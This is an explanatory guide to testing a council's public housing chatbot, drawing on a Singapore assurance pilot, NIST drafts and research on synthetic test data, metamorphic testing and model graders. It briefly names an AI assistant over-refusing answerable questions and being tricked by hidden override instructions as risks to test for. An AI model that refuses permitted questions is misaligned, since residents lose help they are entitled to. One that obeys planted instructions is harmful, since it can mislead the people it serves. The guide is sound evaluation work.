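Published lists of AI risks are long, and few organisations have the resources to test for everything on them. The Global AI Assurance Pilot provides useful evidence on how organisations choose. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the pilot with IMDA in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or on its way to launch, and an outside firm had to test the application itself,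 whether or not it also tested the underlying model. Sixteen applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Of all 17, twelve served staff and five served customers or citizens.

Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers took on as many as the schedule allowed:

| Risk | Applications tested for it |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
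| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

That makes 50 choices, or about three risks per application. The same heading could cover very different worries. For HealthHub, a public health assistant in Singapore, unsafe content meant anything that might endanger someone's wellbeing, for example on drinking or mental health. For a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, it meant content that offended religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Checkmate, which fact-checks suspected scams, worried that attackers would get its service to label fraudulent messages as authentic.

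The council should not copy the ranking in the table. Most of the applications served staff and had a person checking the output, whereas the council's assistant answers the public without anyone checking first. The organisers also did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what deployers cared about, but not of whether they chose well.

The participants narrowed down the risks to test in two ways. Some began with a comprehensive catalogue of risks, often one mapped to regulations, and rated every entry by how much it mattered for their own use. PwC and Standard Chartered did this for a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, where a central concern was breaking the rules on investment advice. Others ignored the catalogues at first and asked what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. Changi Airport and its testers did this for a chatbot that helps travellers.

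The Foundation considers the catalogue more reassuring where compliance is a key concern, and the other approach faster but harder to justify afterwards. The two approaches are also likely to miss different things. A catalogue will include attacks that the council's housing officers have never seen and may never think of, such as hidden instructions in a message meant to override the assistant's own. But it won't contain the local rule that residents misunderstand every winter, which an officer will mention within minutes.

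The council should start with two or three housing officers and a list of recent complaints, then use a catalogue to find risks they missed. An organisation that expects to defend its choices to a regulator should probably go through the catalogue first and record why it dropped each risk. In either case, a short catalogue is enough for a small team. IMDA's has five entries: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the safeguards.

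Using the supplier's list of tests is usually a mistake, even though it is the quickest way to get one. A supplier with thousands of customers tests for problems they share, such as hateful language or well-known attacks, and has no reason to test the council's deadlines. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, suggests four questions to ask before relying on an evaluation. The last, about what the evaluators did not test, is the one to put to a supplier first. The supplier's list can still be one of the catalogues used to search for gaps.

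### Ranking what is left

IMDA's factors give the council a fairly clear picture of how severe and how likely failures would be. Severity is higher because housing is a high-stakes field, many of the residents are vulnerable, and anyone can use the assistant, though the lack of any connection to case records or payments lowers it. Failure is more likely because residents can write whatever they like, their questions are often ambiguous, and the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, or more than 650 a day, which is far more than officers could read.

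The invented ranking below combines these judgements.

| Rank | Risk | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong answer about eligibility or a deadline leads a resident to lose support | High | Medium; thousands of conversations a month raise these subjects |
| 2 | The assistant fails to hand over an emergency | Very high | Low; emergencies are rare and many contain obvious words |
| 3 | Some groups get worse answers, such as people writing in a second language | High for those groups | Unknown until somebody tests it |
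| 4 | The assistant refuses or hands over questions it could have answered | Low to medium | High |
| 5 | Someone tricks the assistant into promising support or revealing information | Medium | Low; it has no access to case records |

Teams often multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, which can rank a rare disaster below a common nuisance. The council therefore uses its ranking only to divide its testing effort, and decides separately how many failures of each kind to tolerate. It tolerates fewer missed emergencies than wrong answers, even though missed emergencies rank second.

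A team that chose its tests by convenience would rank these risks in almost the reverse order. It can easily test resistance to well-known tricks with existing prompts, and anybody can count refusals. For the first risk, a housing officer has to work out the right answer to each question and decide how much a wrong one would harm the resident. The hardest risks to test are often specific to the service, so the team should agree on the ranking before discussing which tools are available.

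### From a risk to a requirement

"The assistant gives accurate information" describes a hope. A testable requirement has to state the situation, the behaviour and what counts as a failure. For the top risk, the council could write:

*When a resident asks about eligibility or a deadline, the assistant gives no rule, amount or date that the policy page in force does not support, and leaves out no condition that the resident needs. A failure is harmful if a resident who acted on the answer could lose support, miss a deadline or abandon a valid claim.*

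"Support" needs a precise definition. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard measure of faithfulness to a source can mean either that the source backs up the answer or only that it does not contradict it. If the assistant invents a two-week grace period for late forms and the policy page does not mention grace periods, the answer fails under the first meaning but passes under the second, even though a resident who trusted it would miss the deadline.

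The clause about omissions addresses another problem from the pilot. Completeness scores for summaries typically weight every fact equally, but a summary of a colonoscopy report can be worthless if it leaves out the number of polyps. For the council, an answer could list nine correct conditions and omit the tenth, that the resident must apply within a month. That answer would score 90% if every fact counted equally, but under the requirement above, it is a harmful failure.

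The other four risks need the same treatment. For needless refusals, the council could use the measure from Changi Airport, where testers calculated the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have been able to answer. Without this requirement, an assistant could pass the first one by refusing every question, since it would never give a wrong answer.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

With five risks and several kinds of test, it's easy to lose track of which test provides evidence about which risk. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is a draft method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. It tests a system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation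 wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a short university notice, describes them as "targeted measurement domains".

Marks gives the four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the means of measuring it.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment and collects the data.
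4. Synthesise and interrogate: it interprets the results to support a decision.

NIST gives an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on conducting one. The council's version might have a Block for each of its five risks. One Event could be a scripted run of several hundred questions, and another could be an afternoon when housing officers play residents in distress. The Tools could include a grading sheet and a script that searches the conversation logs for missed hand-overs. The afternoon with the officers would produce data on emergencies, wrong answers and needless refusals, so a single Event can serve several Blocks. A grid of Events against Blocks would show the council any risk it had ranked but forgotten to test.

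The method depends heavily on the objectives set in the first stage. If the council's only objective were "fewer calls to the housing desk", it could complete all four stages and still learn nothing about whether residents lost support. Marks, a consultant with long experience of technology risk assessments, warns that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. NIST took comments on this initial public draft until 6 October 2026, and the draft's terms and stages may still change. In the meantime, the council can use the grid without adopting the draft's vocabulary.

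### Setting the threshold before testing

An acceptance threshold is the test result the system must reach before the organisation deploys it, and it is fixed before testing starts. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own threshold and describes two kinds.

A hard gate applies where even rare failures are unacceptable, usually because the harm is severe or irreversible. For illegal content or a subject such as self-harm, IMDA sets the threshold at zero failures on the test cases, and the developer fixes and retests the system until it meets that threshold. The council should apply a hard gate to missed emergencies. Passing would show that the assistant handles the emergencies its testers thought of, but it could still miss others.

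Where zero failures is unrealistic, the organisation can set a comparative threshold. IMDA suggests comparing the application with the people who did the work before, similar applications, the underlying model or the previous version. For a new service, the comparison with people is usually the most informative because it measures the application against the process it replaces.

IMDA also allows an organisation with no other reference point to base its threshold on a quick trial with part of the test data. This is practical, but it comes close to setting the pass mark after seeing the results. If the council has to do this, it should keep the trial questions out of the final test and write down the harm it will accept before seeing the trial scores.

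A threshold set for one purpose can be badly wrong for another. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses to a set of 1,600 prompts, which allows up to 80 unsafe ones. That is reasonable for Litmus because the prompts are deliberate attempts to provoke the application, which most users never make, and because a single failure on the most serious subjects calls for investigation whatever the overall score. If the council adopted 95% as its threshold for correct advice, it would be accepting wrong advice in up to 1,000 conversations a month.

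The council instead sets this threshold for its top risk: *harmful wrong answers about eligibility or deadlines in under 0.5% of conversations*.

A limit expressed as a percentage "of conversations" depends on which conversations are counted. Suppose that 8,000 of the 20,000 monthly conversations concern eligibility or deadlines. The limit of 100 harmful conversations a month is 0.5% of the total but 1.25% of those 8,000. A tester who asks only about eligibility and deadlines should therefore compare the result with 1.25%. If the supplier uses one percentage and the council uses the other, they can disagree about whether the assistant passed the same test.

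### Whether 100 harmful answers a month are acceptable

A limit of 0.5% still allows up to 100 harmful conversations a month, or 1,200 a year, and each could lead to a household losing its support. Most residents would presumably not accept that if the council asked them.

They might answer differently if they knew how often the telephone desk gives harmful answers. The council needs that rate to judge whether 0.5% is strict or lax, and can estimate it by having experienced officers grade 1,000 recorded calls under the same definition of harm. If the officers found 12 harmful answers, or 1.2%, the desk would produce about 240 a month from 20,000 enquiries, and an assistant at its limit would be a clear improvement. If they found two, the desk would produce about 40, and moving residents to the assistant could harm 60 more people every month.

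The number of enquiries answered matters as well as the error rate. Perhaps the desk answers only 8,000 calls a month because other callers give up waiting. At 1.2%, it would give about 96 harmful answers, nearly as many as the assistant's 100. Another 12,000 enquiries would go unanswered, and some of those callers would miss a deadline too, but the desk's error rate does not include them.

Even if the assistant compares well with officers overall, its errors may be concentrated in one group. Officers' mistakes vary from day to day, but an assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone in the same position. If 90 conversations a month came from people in shared tenancies, the assistant could mislead all of them and still pass, with an overall error rate of 0.45%. The council therefore also needs an error limit for each main topic and group of residents.

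The council can also make the errors less harmful. It could promise to treat a late application as on time whenever the conversation log shows that the assistant gave the wrong date. Many residents would then be inconvenienced rather than lose their claims, but the promise wouldn't help those who wrongly concluded that they didn't qualify and never came back.

On balance, 0.5% is an acceptable limit for a launch if the telephone desk does no better, no topic or group exceeds its own limit, and the council honours the dates its assistant gives. If any of these conditions fails, meeting the overall limit is not enough to justify a launch. The council should also lower the limit once it has a working version, since IMDA expects a new version to be at least as safe as the one before.

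All of this has to be written down before the first test. If the assistant then scores 0.8%, somebody will point out that 1% is a rounder number, that the desk was having a good month, or that a few of the failures weren't really harmful. Any of these may be true, but nobody would have raised them if the score had been 0.4%. Changing the definition of "harmful" is the hardest of these changes to notice, because the threshold stays the same.

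IMDA lets organisations raise or lower a threshold after testing, but lowering it requires a proper justification, such as a new safeguard later in the process. The council should record the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. The head of the housing service should sign the change, because the team that built the assistant has an interest in it passing. The council should then test the assistant on a new set of questions.

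### Matching the effort to the stakes

Many participants in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. Most used only a few hundred test cases, which the organisers attribute to the time participants had spent deciding what to test and how. A council with 100 hours might spend 45 on harmful wrong answers, 25 on emergencies, 15 on differences between groups, 10 on needless refusals and 5 on tricks and disclosure. Even a minor risk gets a few hours because IMDA recommends a small, representative test for basic hygiene where a risk isn't material.

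IMDA distinguishes between the breadth of testing, which is the range of topics, users and intentions covered, and its depth, which is how thoroughly testers examine each one. Testers add depth by repeating runs, trying finer variations of the same question and looking at the worst score as well as the average. The council needs to test across all its policy pages, since it can't know in advance which ones will cause problems, but it should test in depth only on deadlines, income limits and emergencies.

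When a team cannot repeat every test, IMDA suggests running every prompt once and repeating only some, such as those that drew borderline answers. This saves a lot of time but can miss intermittent faults. If the assistant gives the wrong deadline one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of producing the right deadline, and nobody would then mark that question for repetition. The council should therefore repeat every question about a deadline, even if the first answer was correct.

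The division of hours applies only to the deployment the council has described. If the council later connected the assistant to residents' case records, disclosure would move from fifth place to near the top, and testing for it would need far more than five hours.

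## Building and documenting the test assets

The council now has five ranked risks, a threshold for the top one and about 100 hours available, but no test assets. These are everything needed to repeat a test: the cases, data, expected answers, scoring rules, scripts, environment settings and results. Teams tend to keep only the questions. If the assistant fails a question a year later that it used to pass, nobody can tell whether the model, the policy page or the expected answer has changed.

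### What to record

Each case needs a record complete enough for a stranger to run the test and reach the same verdict. A completed record for the council's assistant might look like this (the policy is invented too):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and version | HS-147, version 2 |
| Question | "letter dated 3 nov says no to housing help. how long have i got" |
| Origin | Call to the housing desk in May 2026; an officer removed personal details and changed the date |
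| Dates | Written 15 October 2026; revised 5 November after the policy page changed |
| Purpose | Check that the assistant gives the right deadline for challenging a decision |
| Requirement and risk | Accuracy on eligibility and deadlines; risk 1 |
| Settings | First message of a conversation; clock set to Tuesday 10 November 2026, 19:30; policy pages as of 5 November |
| Expected answer | Must give 24 November, or 21 days from the date on the letter, and explain how to send the challenge. Must not mention a grace period or predict the outcome |
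| Harmful failure | Any later deadline, or no deadline |
| Approved by | A senior housing officer who did not help build the assistant, 6 November 2026 |
| Use | Final test only |
| Known gaps | Does not cover residents who have lost the letter or know only when it arrived |
| Next review | When the policy page changes, or by 30 April 2027 |

The clock setting is easy to forget. Without it, a tester who ran this case in January would mark the assistant wrong for correctly telling the resident that the deadline had passed.

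The council also needs one file for each test run. It should hold the versions of the model and instructions, the filter settings, a copy of all 140 policy pages, the script, the scoring rules, the number of repeats and every reply in full. The council can grade the saved replies again under a corrected rule, even if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

NIST has a draft template that covers the test set as a whole. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines an AI dataset as one intended for training or evaluating AI, which includes test sets. Its default profile for datasets requires a description, an account of what the data contain and how the provider built them, and a version number for the documentation. If the dataset has a defined task, as a test set does, the provider must also report how it checked that the data suit that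 task. Recommended fields include data sources, the role of annotators, the share of synthetic data, if any, and limitations that users might not notice. The change log and the division of the data into parts are optional, but the council should treat both as compulsory, because it cannot interpret an old score without them.

The template describes a dataset as a whole, so it does not replace the records of individual cases. It also leaves out complete AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature. The council therefore still needs its run file. But the template applies to public documentation even when the data stay private, so the council can publish a description of its test set without revealing the questions. The draft is voluntary. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST has said that the next revision may be the final one.

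### Where the cases come from

| Source | Covers well | Main cost | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, such as calls and emails | Real problems in residents' own words | Removing personal details; checking old answers against current policy | People who never got through to the desk |
| Live conversations with the assistant | How people actually use it | Detailed logs, privacy safeguards | Everything before launch; residents who avoid the assistant |
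| Cases written by experts | Rare and serious situations, exceptions in the policy | Housing officers' time | Misunderstandings that no longer occur to an expert |
| Synthetic cases, written by a model from the policy pages | Every page, in large numbers | Checking the questions and answers | Vague questions, and questions that no page answers |
| Simulated users, played by a model | Long conversations with many variations | Setting up characters, reading transcripts | Impatience, confusion, unusual ways of writing |
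| Adversarial cases | Deliberate tricks and abuse | Specialist skill | How often ordinary residents meet a failure |

No single source of test data would be enough for the council, and most organisations struggle to find even one. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 13 of the 17 participants had difficulty finding or generating relevant test data. The next most common problems, privacy constraints and technical access, affected five participants each. Changi General Hospital in Singapore was relatively fortunate because it had historical patient records, but these needed new annotations before anyone could use them for automated tests.

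The testers used simulation for ten applications, use-specific data for nine, adversarial red teaming for seven and public benchmarks for five. The Foundation's executive summary ranks use-specific data first, which does not match its chart, but the two categories overlap because both can contain synthetic cases. Tests usually had a few hundred cases, but two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens or even hundreds of thousands, which is feasible only with automation. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and warns that a fixed list of questions is a poor test of long conversations.

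### How well synthetic cases predict real results

Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. The council could do the same with its policy pages and have 2,000 questions the same day. Fairly direct evidence is now available on how far the council could trust the resulting score.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot that answers students' administrative questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and documents, using Google's Gemini Notebook on its default settings. They also collected 322 questions from 89 people by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8, with "Session end date?" a typical example.

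| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that depends on the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no single source that answers them | 0% | 49% |
| Right source among the top five search results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row covers only the 165 student questions that had a source to find. Even the 53–55% score overstates how well the search software works. The students' questions concentrated on so few sources that a program that always returned the same five popular ones would have scored 54.5%, as well as the best configuration tested.

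Relying on the synthetic questions would also have led to choosing the wrong product. Hybrid search, which matches keywords as well as meaning, scored best on them, at 89.6%. On the students' questions it scored 52.7%, while the same software without keyword matching scored 54.5%. The difference is three questions out of 165, too few to show that hybrid search was worse, but it scored no higher and took 1.7 times as long.

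The most important figure for the council is probably the 49% of questions that needed live or personal information, or were too ambiguous to match to one source. Residents will also ask questions like "any news on my claim?", which the assistant can't answer because it has no access to case records. It should hand these questions over, but a test set generated from the policy pages would never check whether it does.

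The gap may be a different size in other settings. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot. A generator instructed to write short, vague questions might also have produced questions closer to the students'.

Synthetic questions did better in some of the comparisons in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025). The study tested systems that answer questions from documents, using four datasets with about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions each. When the study varied how much text the system retrieved, both kinds of question ranked the settings in a similar order. When it varied the language model that wrote the answers, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed, possibly because the synthetic questions and answers, which GPT-4o wrote, favoured models with a certain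 style. These rankings are rough evidence, because they cover only four retrieval settings and five models. But the systems consistently scored worse on the human questions, as in Warsaw, even though this study left out questions that the documents could not answer.

The council can therefore use synthetic cases to find pages the assistant handles badly, and perhaps to adjust how much text it retrieves. It should not use them to choose a model or to decide whether harmful answers stay under 0.5%. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. Two housing officers could do this in a week at the front desk.

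Simulated users have a similar bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed little realistic frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Its simulators were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This is a serious problem when testing for the council's third risk, worse answers for some groups, because the simulation may be least realistic for the people the test is meant to protect. The council should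 investigate if the assistant fails with a patient, articulate simulated resident, but a pass is little evidence of how it will perform with residents who are neither.

### When no single answer is correct

The assistant can explain a deadline correctly in many ways, so comparing its reply word for word with a model answer doesn't work. The record above instead lists what a reply must and must not contain. Such a list can also specify actions. For "any news on my claim?", the assistant should offer to hand over, in any polite wording.

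Writing these lists takes time, and metamorphic testing makes each one go further. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998, according to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a metamorphic relation has the form

*Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))*

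where *f* is the system, *x₁* the original input and *x₂* the changed one. If the inputs stand in relation *Rᵢ*, the outputs must stand in relation *Rₒ*. The procedure is:

1. State the change to the input and what should happen to the output.
2. Take an existing question, the source case.
3. Make the change to produce a follow-up case.
4. Run both with the same instructions, policy pages and clock.
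5. Compare the replies, and have a person look at any pair that breaks the relation.

Three relations would suit the council:

- **Move the date.** If the letter in case HS-147 is dated 27 October instead of 3 November, the deadline must move from 24 to 17 November.
- **Change the English.** If a tester rewrites a question as someone still learning English might, keeping every fact, the amounts, dates and conditions in the reply must stay the same. The tone and length may change.
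- **Add an emergency.** If the resident adds "bailiffs are coming tomorrow" to any question at all, the reply must become an immediate hand-over or, outside office hours, begin with the emergency number.

Applied to 200 source questions, the last two relations alone produce 400 new tests, and nobody has to write another expected answer.

Some of the alarms will be false. In the date example, the assistant might correctly reply "21 days from the date on the letter" both times, but a script looking for a changed date would report a failure. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and on average 18% of the tests failed. They inspected 937 of the failures by hand, and Terragni reports that about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the rate of false alarms ranged from 0%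 to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, so a current system may well fail less often. The false alarms are likely to persist, though, because most come from the ambiguity of language. A paraphrase can shift the meaning, and two different replies can both be acceptable.

Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes. If the assistant wrongly gives residents 28 days, moving the letter's date by a week will still move the deadline by a week, so the test will pass. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, tests with known answers found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught 11% of the failures that those tests missed, so the council needs both. Terragni's advice to start with five to ten relations seems about right for a small team, which has to run the tests and check the alarms.

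### Coverage

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends tracing test cases to requirements, design and risks, and the council can do this by sorting its records. If no case refers to the sixth operating limit, under which the assistant stops answering when it cannot reach the policy pages, that limit is untested even if the council has 1,000 cases. A case that refers to no requirement is also worth checking, because either the case is unnecessary or the team forgot to record something important.

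Coverage figures need a stated denominator. The Cross-Government Testing Community gives the example of testing 100% of the scenarios in the requirements and 85% of the identified edge cases. The 85% is a share of the edge cases somebody thought of, so a shorter list would make it easier to reach.

The council should build two test sets, because covering its policy pages can be very different from covering its residents' questions, as the Warsaw figures show. One set should be a random sample of real enquiries in their natural proportions, which the council can use to estimate how often the assistant gives harmful answers. The other should have at least one case for every policy page, and many more for emergencies, to find faults. The council should never pool the two scores. If a third of the combined cases were emergencies, for example, the overall failure rate wouldn't reflect the mix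 of enquiries the housing service actually receives.

Suppose the council also wants to test combinations of five conditions: the topic (four values), who is asking (three), the style of writing (three), whether an officer is on duty (two) and whether the resident has stated their income (two). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, before any repeat runs. When a team cannot try them all, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests combinatorial testing, which means testing a sample of the possible combinations. A common version, pairwise testing, chooses cases so that every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition. Here that takes at least 12 cases, because the four topics and three kinds of resident already form 12 pairs, and 12 are enough to cover the other pairs too.

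Pairwise testing finds faults that depend on two conditions, such as a wrong deadline whenever a relative asks about one. It can miss faults that depend on three, such as a wrong deadline only when a relative asks at night. The council can accept that risk for needless refusals, but for emergencies it should test all the combinations it can list.

### Keeping test data apart and up to date

Besides withholding the final test cases from the people who tune the system, a team can design cases from the requirements before anyone builds the system, when testers don't yet know of any weaknesses to avoid. The Digital Transformation Agency lists both among the ways to meet its mandatory requirement to reduce bias in testing.

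Leaks are usually unintentional. A developer may read a failed case and add a line to the instructions that fixes only that question. Someone may paste good test answers into the instructions as examples, or save the test file in the folder that the assistant searches. Near-duplicates can leak too, so if one telephone call produced three versions of a question, all three belong in the same set. The contract should also forbid the supplier to train on the council's test conversations.

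The council can look for several signs of a leak:

- The assistant scores much better on old cases than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.
- It passes a question but fails a faithful rewording of it.
- Its replies repeat phrases that occur only in the expected answers.
- It still gives the council's local rule after a tester has removed the page that contains it.

Any of these is a good reason to write fresh questions before trusting the score, though none is proof. New cases may simply be harder, and an assistant might know a local rule because the council's website was in the model's training data.

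A practical arrangement is to keep one set of test cases for development, one for the final test and a reserve that only the test lead can open. Once developers have studied a case that failed in the final test, it moves to the development set and a case from the reserve replaces it. Most teams should expect to fail their first final test, so they need a reserve large enough for a second.

The council should retire a case when the policy behind it no longer applies, or when competent officers can't agree on the right answer. If a policy change affects only the expected answer, an officer can revise the case and give it a new version number. The council should keep cases that the assistant always passes, because it may fail them after the next update. It should archive retired cases with the date and reason, since earlier results depend on them.

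New cases should come mainly from recent enquiries, including any that led to an incident. Refreshing the test set twice a year would suit a service whose policies change several times a year, with an extra review whenever a policy page changes. Each refresh makes scores harder to compare over time, so the council can run the same version of the assistant on both the old and new sets. If it scores 96% on the old questions and 91% on the new ones, the five-point difference comes from the questions, and the next version's score on the new set should be compared with 91%.

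## Scoring outputs and deciding how many tests are enough

Once its test assets are ready, the council can put hundreds of questions to the assistant in an afternoon. It then has to decide which replies pass, and how many passes would show that harmful wrong answers occur in under 0.5% of conversations, the limit it set with its telephone desk in mind. If the grader makes mistakes more often than the assistant does, its scores alone can't show this, however many tests the council runs.

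### Choosing a grader

In the example below, case HS-147, a resident has 21 days from the date on a letter to challenge a decision, so the deadline is 24 November.

| Grader | How it would grade the reply | Main weakness | Pilot applications (table) | Pilot applications (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A housing officer reads it | Slow and expensive; officers sometimes disagree | 14 | 13 |
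| Fixed rule | A script looks for "24 November" or "21 days" | Misses wording that nobody expected | 9 | 10 |
| Text similarity | A program compares it with a model answer | Ignores which words matter | 5 | No figure |
| Language model as judge | A model checks it against the officers' list of what it must and must not contain | Biased, and sometimes inconsistent | 13 | 14 |
| Smaller trained model | A classifier looks for one kind of fault | Useless for other faults | 4 | 4 |

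The counts come from the AI Verify Foundation's pilot of 17 applications, many of which used more than one grader. The counts for experts, rules and language models each differ by one between the table and text of the pilot's report, so it is unclear whether experts or language models were the most common.

Text similarity is the worst choice for the council. The wrong reply "You have 28 days from the date on the letter" would score very well because it differs from a correct one by only one number. "Send it by 24 November" is correct but shares hardly any words with the reference answer, so it would score badly. A fixed rule would score both replies correctly, but it would also pass "The deadline was 24 November, so you are too late", which is wrong because the date in the test is 10 November. Rules work best on outputs with a fixed form. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping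 in language models, checked 200 answers that a program had extracted with rules and text matching. It found three errors, all in a task where matching by text overlap had picked the wrong option.

The council should use rules to score amounts, dates and whether a hand-over took place, and a language model to score wording that no rule can anticipate. Officers should check a sample of both sets of scores and decide which wrong answers are harmful. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The council might, for example, count correct dates but ignore whether a resident could follow the explanation.

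### How language models go wrong as judges

A language model used as a judge can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight such judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still changed 14.7% of those from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Harmless padding also swayed stronger judges less, but it still affected them. If the council uses a judge to compare two versions of the assistant, it should run every comparison in both orders and send an officer the cases where the verdict changes.

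Adding more judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three judges, each right 90% of the time, would be right 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 90% of the time if their mistakes were identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It also cites evidence that language models grading essays penalise minor errors that people overlook. If the council's judges did the same, they would raise too many false alarms.

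How well a judge agrees with people depends on who those people are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the gap. A supplier's claim that its judge "agrees with humans" is therefore of little use to the council unless those humans knew housing policy.

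Agreement also varies with the type of case. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity norms, two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses but on only 92.4% of those to covertly framed prompts. Human annotators also agreed least on the covert prompts. The council should expect similarly lower agreement when residents only hint at an emergency, and should check the grader separately on those cases.

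### Calibrating the grader against human labels

Calibration measures how often the grader agrees with people whose judgement the council trusts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it for every language model used as a judge, on a representative sample. The council could do it as follows:

1. Choose two housing officers who did not build the assistant. They mark each reply as acceptable or wrong and give a reason. A co-founder of the testing firm Ragas, writing in the AI Verify Foundation's report, points out that good reasons can later help to improve the judge.
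2. Draw replies at random from the assistant's test runs. Add wrong replies from earlier versions, because a random sample will contain very few. Don't pick the extra ones from replies the grader has flagged, since that would leave out every mistake it misses.
3. Have the officers grade separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then settle their disagreements. If they disagree often, the definition of a wrong answer needs work before the grader does.
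4. Split the replies into two sets. Adjust the grader's instructions on one set, then freeze them.
5. Run the frozen grader on the other set and count its mistakes in both directions.
6. Repeat the calibration whenever the grader, its instructions or the assistant's model changes.

Suppose step 5 gives these invented results:

| Officers' verdict | Grader flags the reply | Grader passes the reply |
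|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100 replies) | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable (1,000 replies) | 30 | 970 |

The grader's sensitivity, the share of wrong replies that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of acceptable replies that it passes, is 0.97. The council should report both, because overall agreement can be high even when a grader is useless. A grader that passed all 1,100 replies would agree with the officers 91% of the time but catch no errors.

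### Correcting the score for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the grader now flags 5% of 2,000 new replies. The flags include most of the wrong replies and a few of the acceptable ones:

*flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For the council this is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, so about 2.3% of the assistant's replies are wrong. In 10,000 replies, about 230 would be wrong, and the grader would flag 207 of them. It would also flag 293 of the 9,770 acceptable replies, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

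Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it works equally well for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval. That paper measures the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, so its "sensitivity" is what the council calls specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula for failure rates, as here. Anyone who copies the formula should check which outcome counts as positive, because swapping sensitivity and specificity changes the result.

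The interval has to include uncertainty about the grader as well as about the assistant. With the calibration above and 2,000 test replies, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 4.0%. If the officers had checked only 200 acceptable replies instead of 1,000, the interval would run from zero to nearly 5%. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty about the grader comes from its specificity, so the officers' time is best spent checking many acceptable replies.

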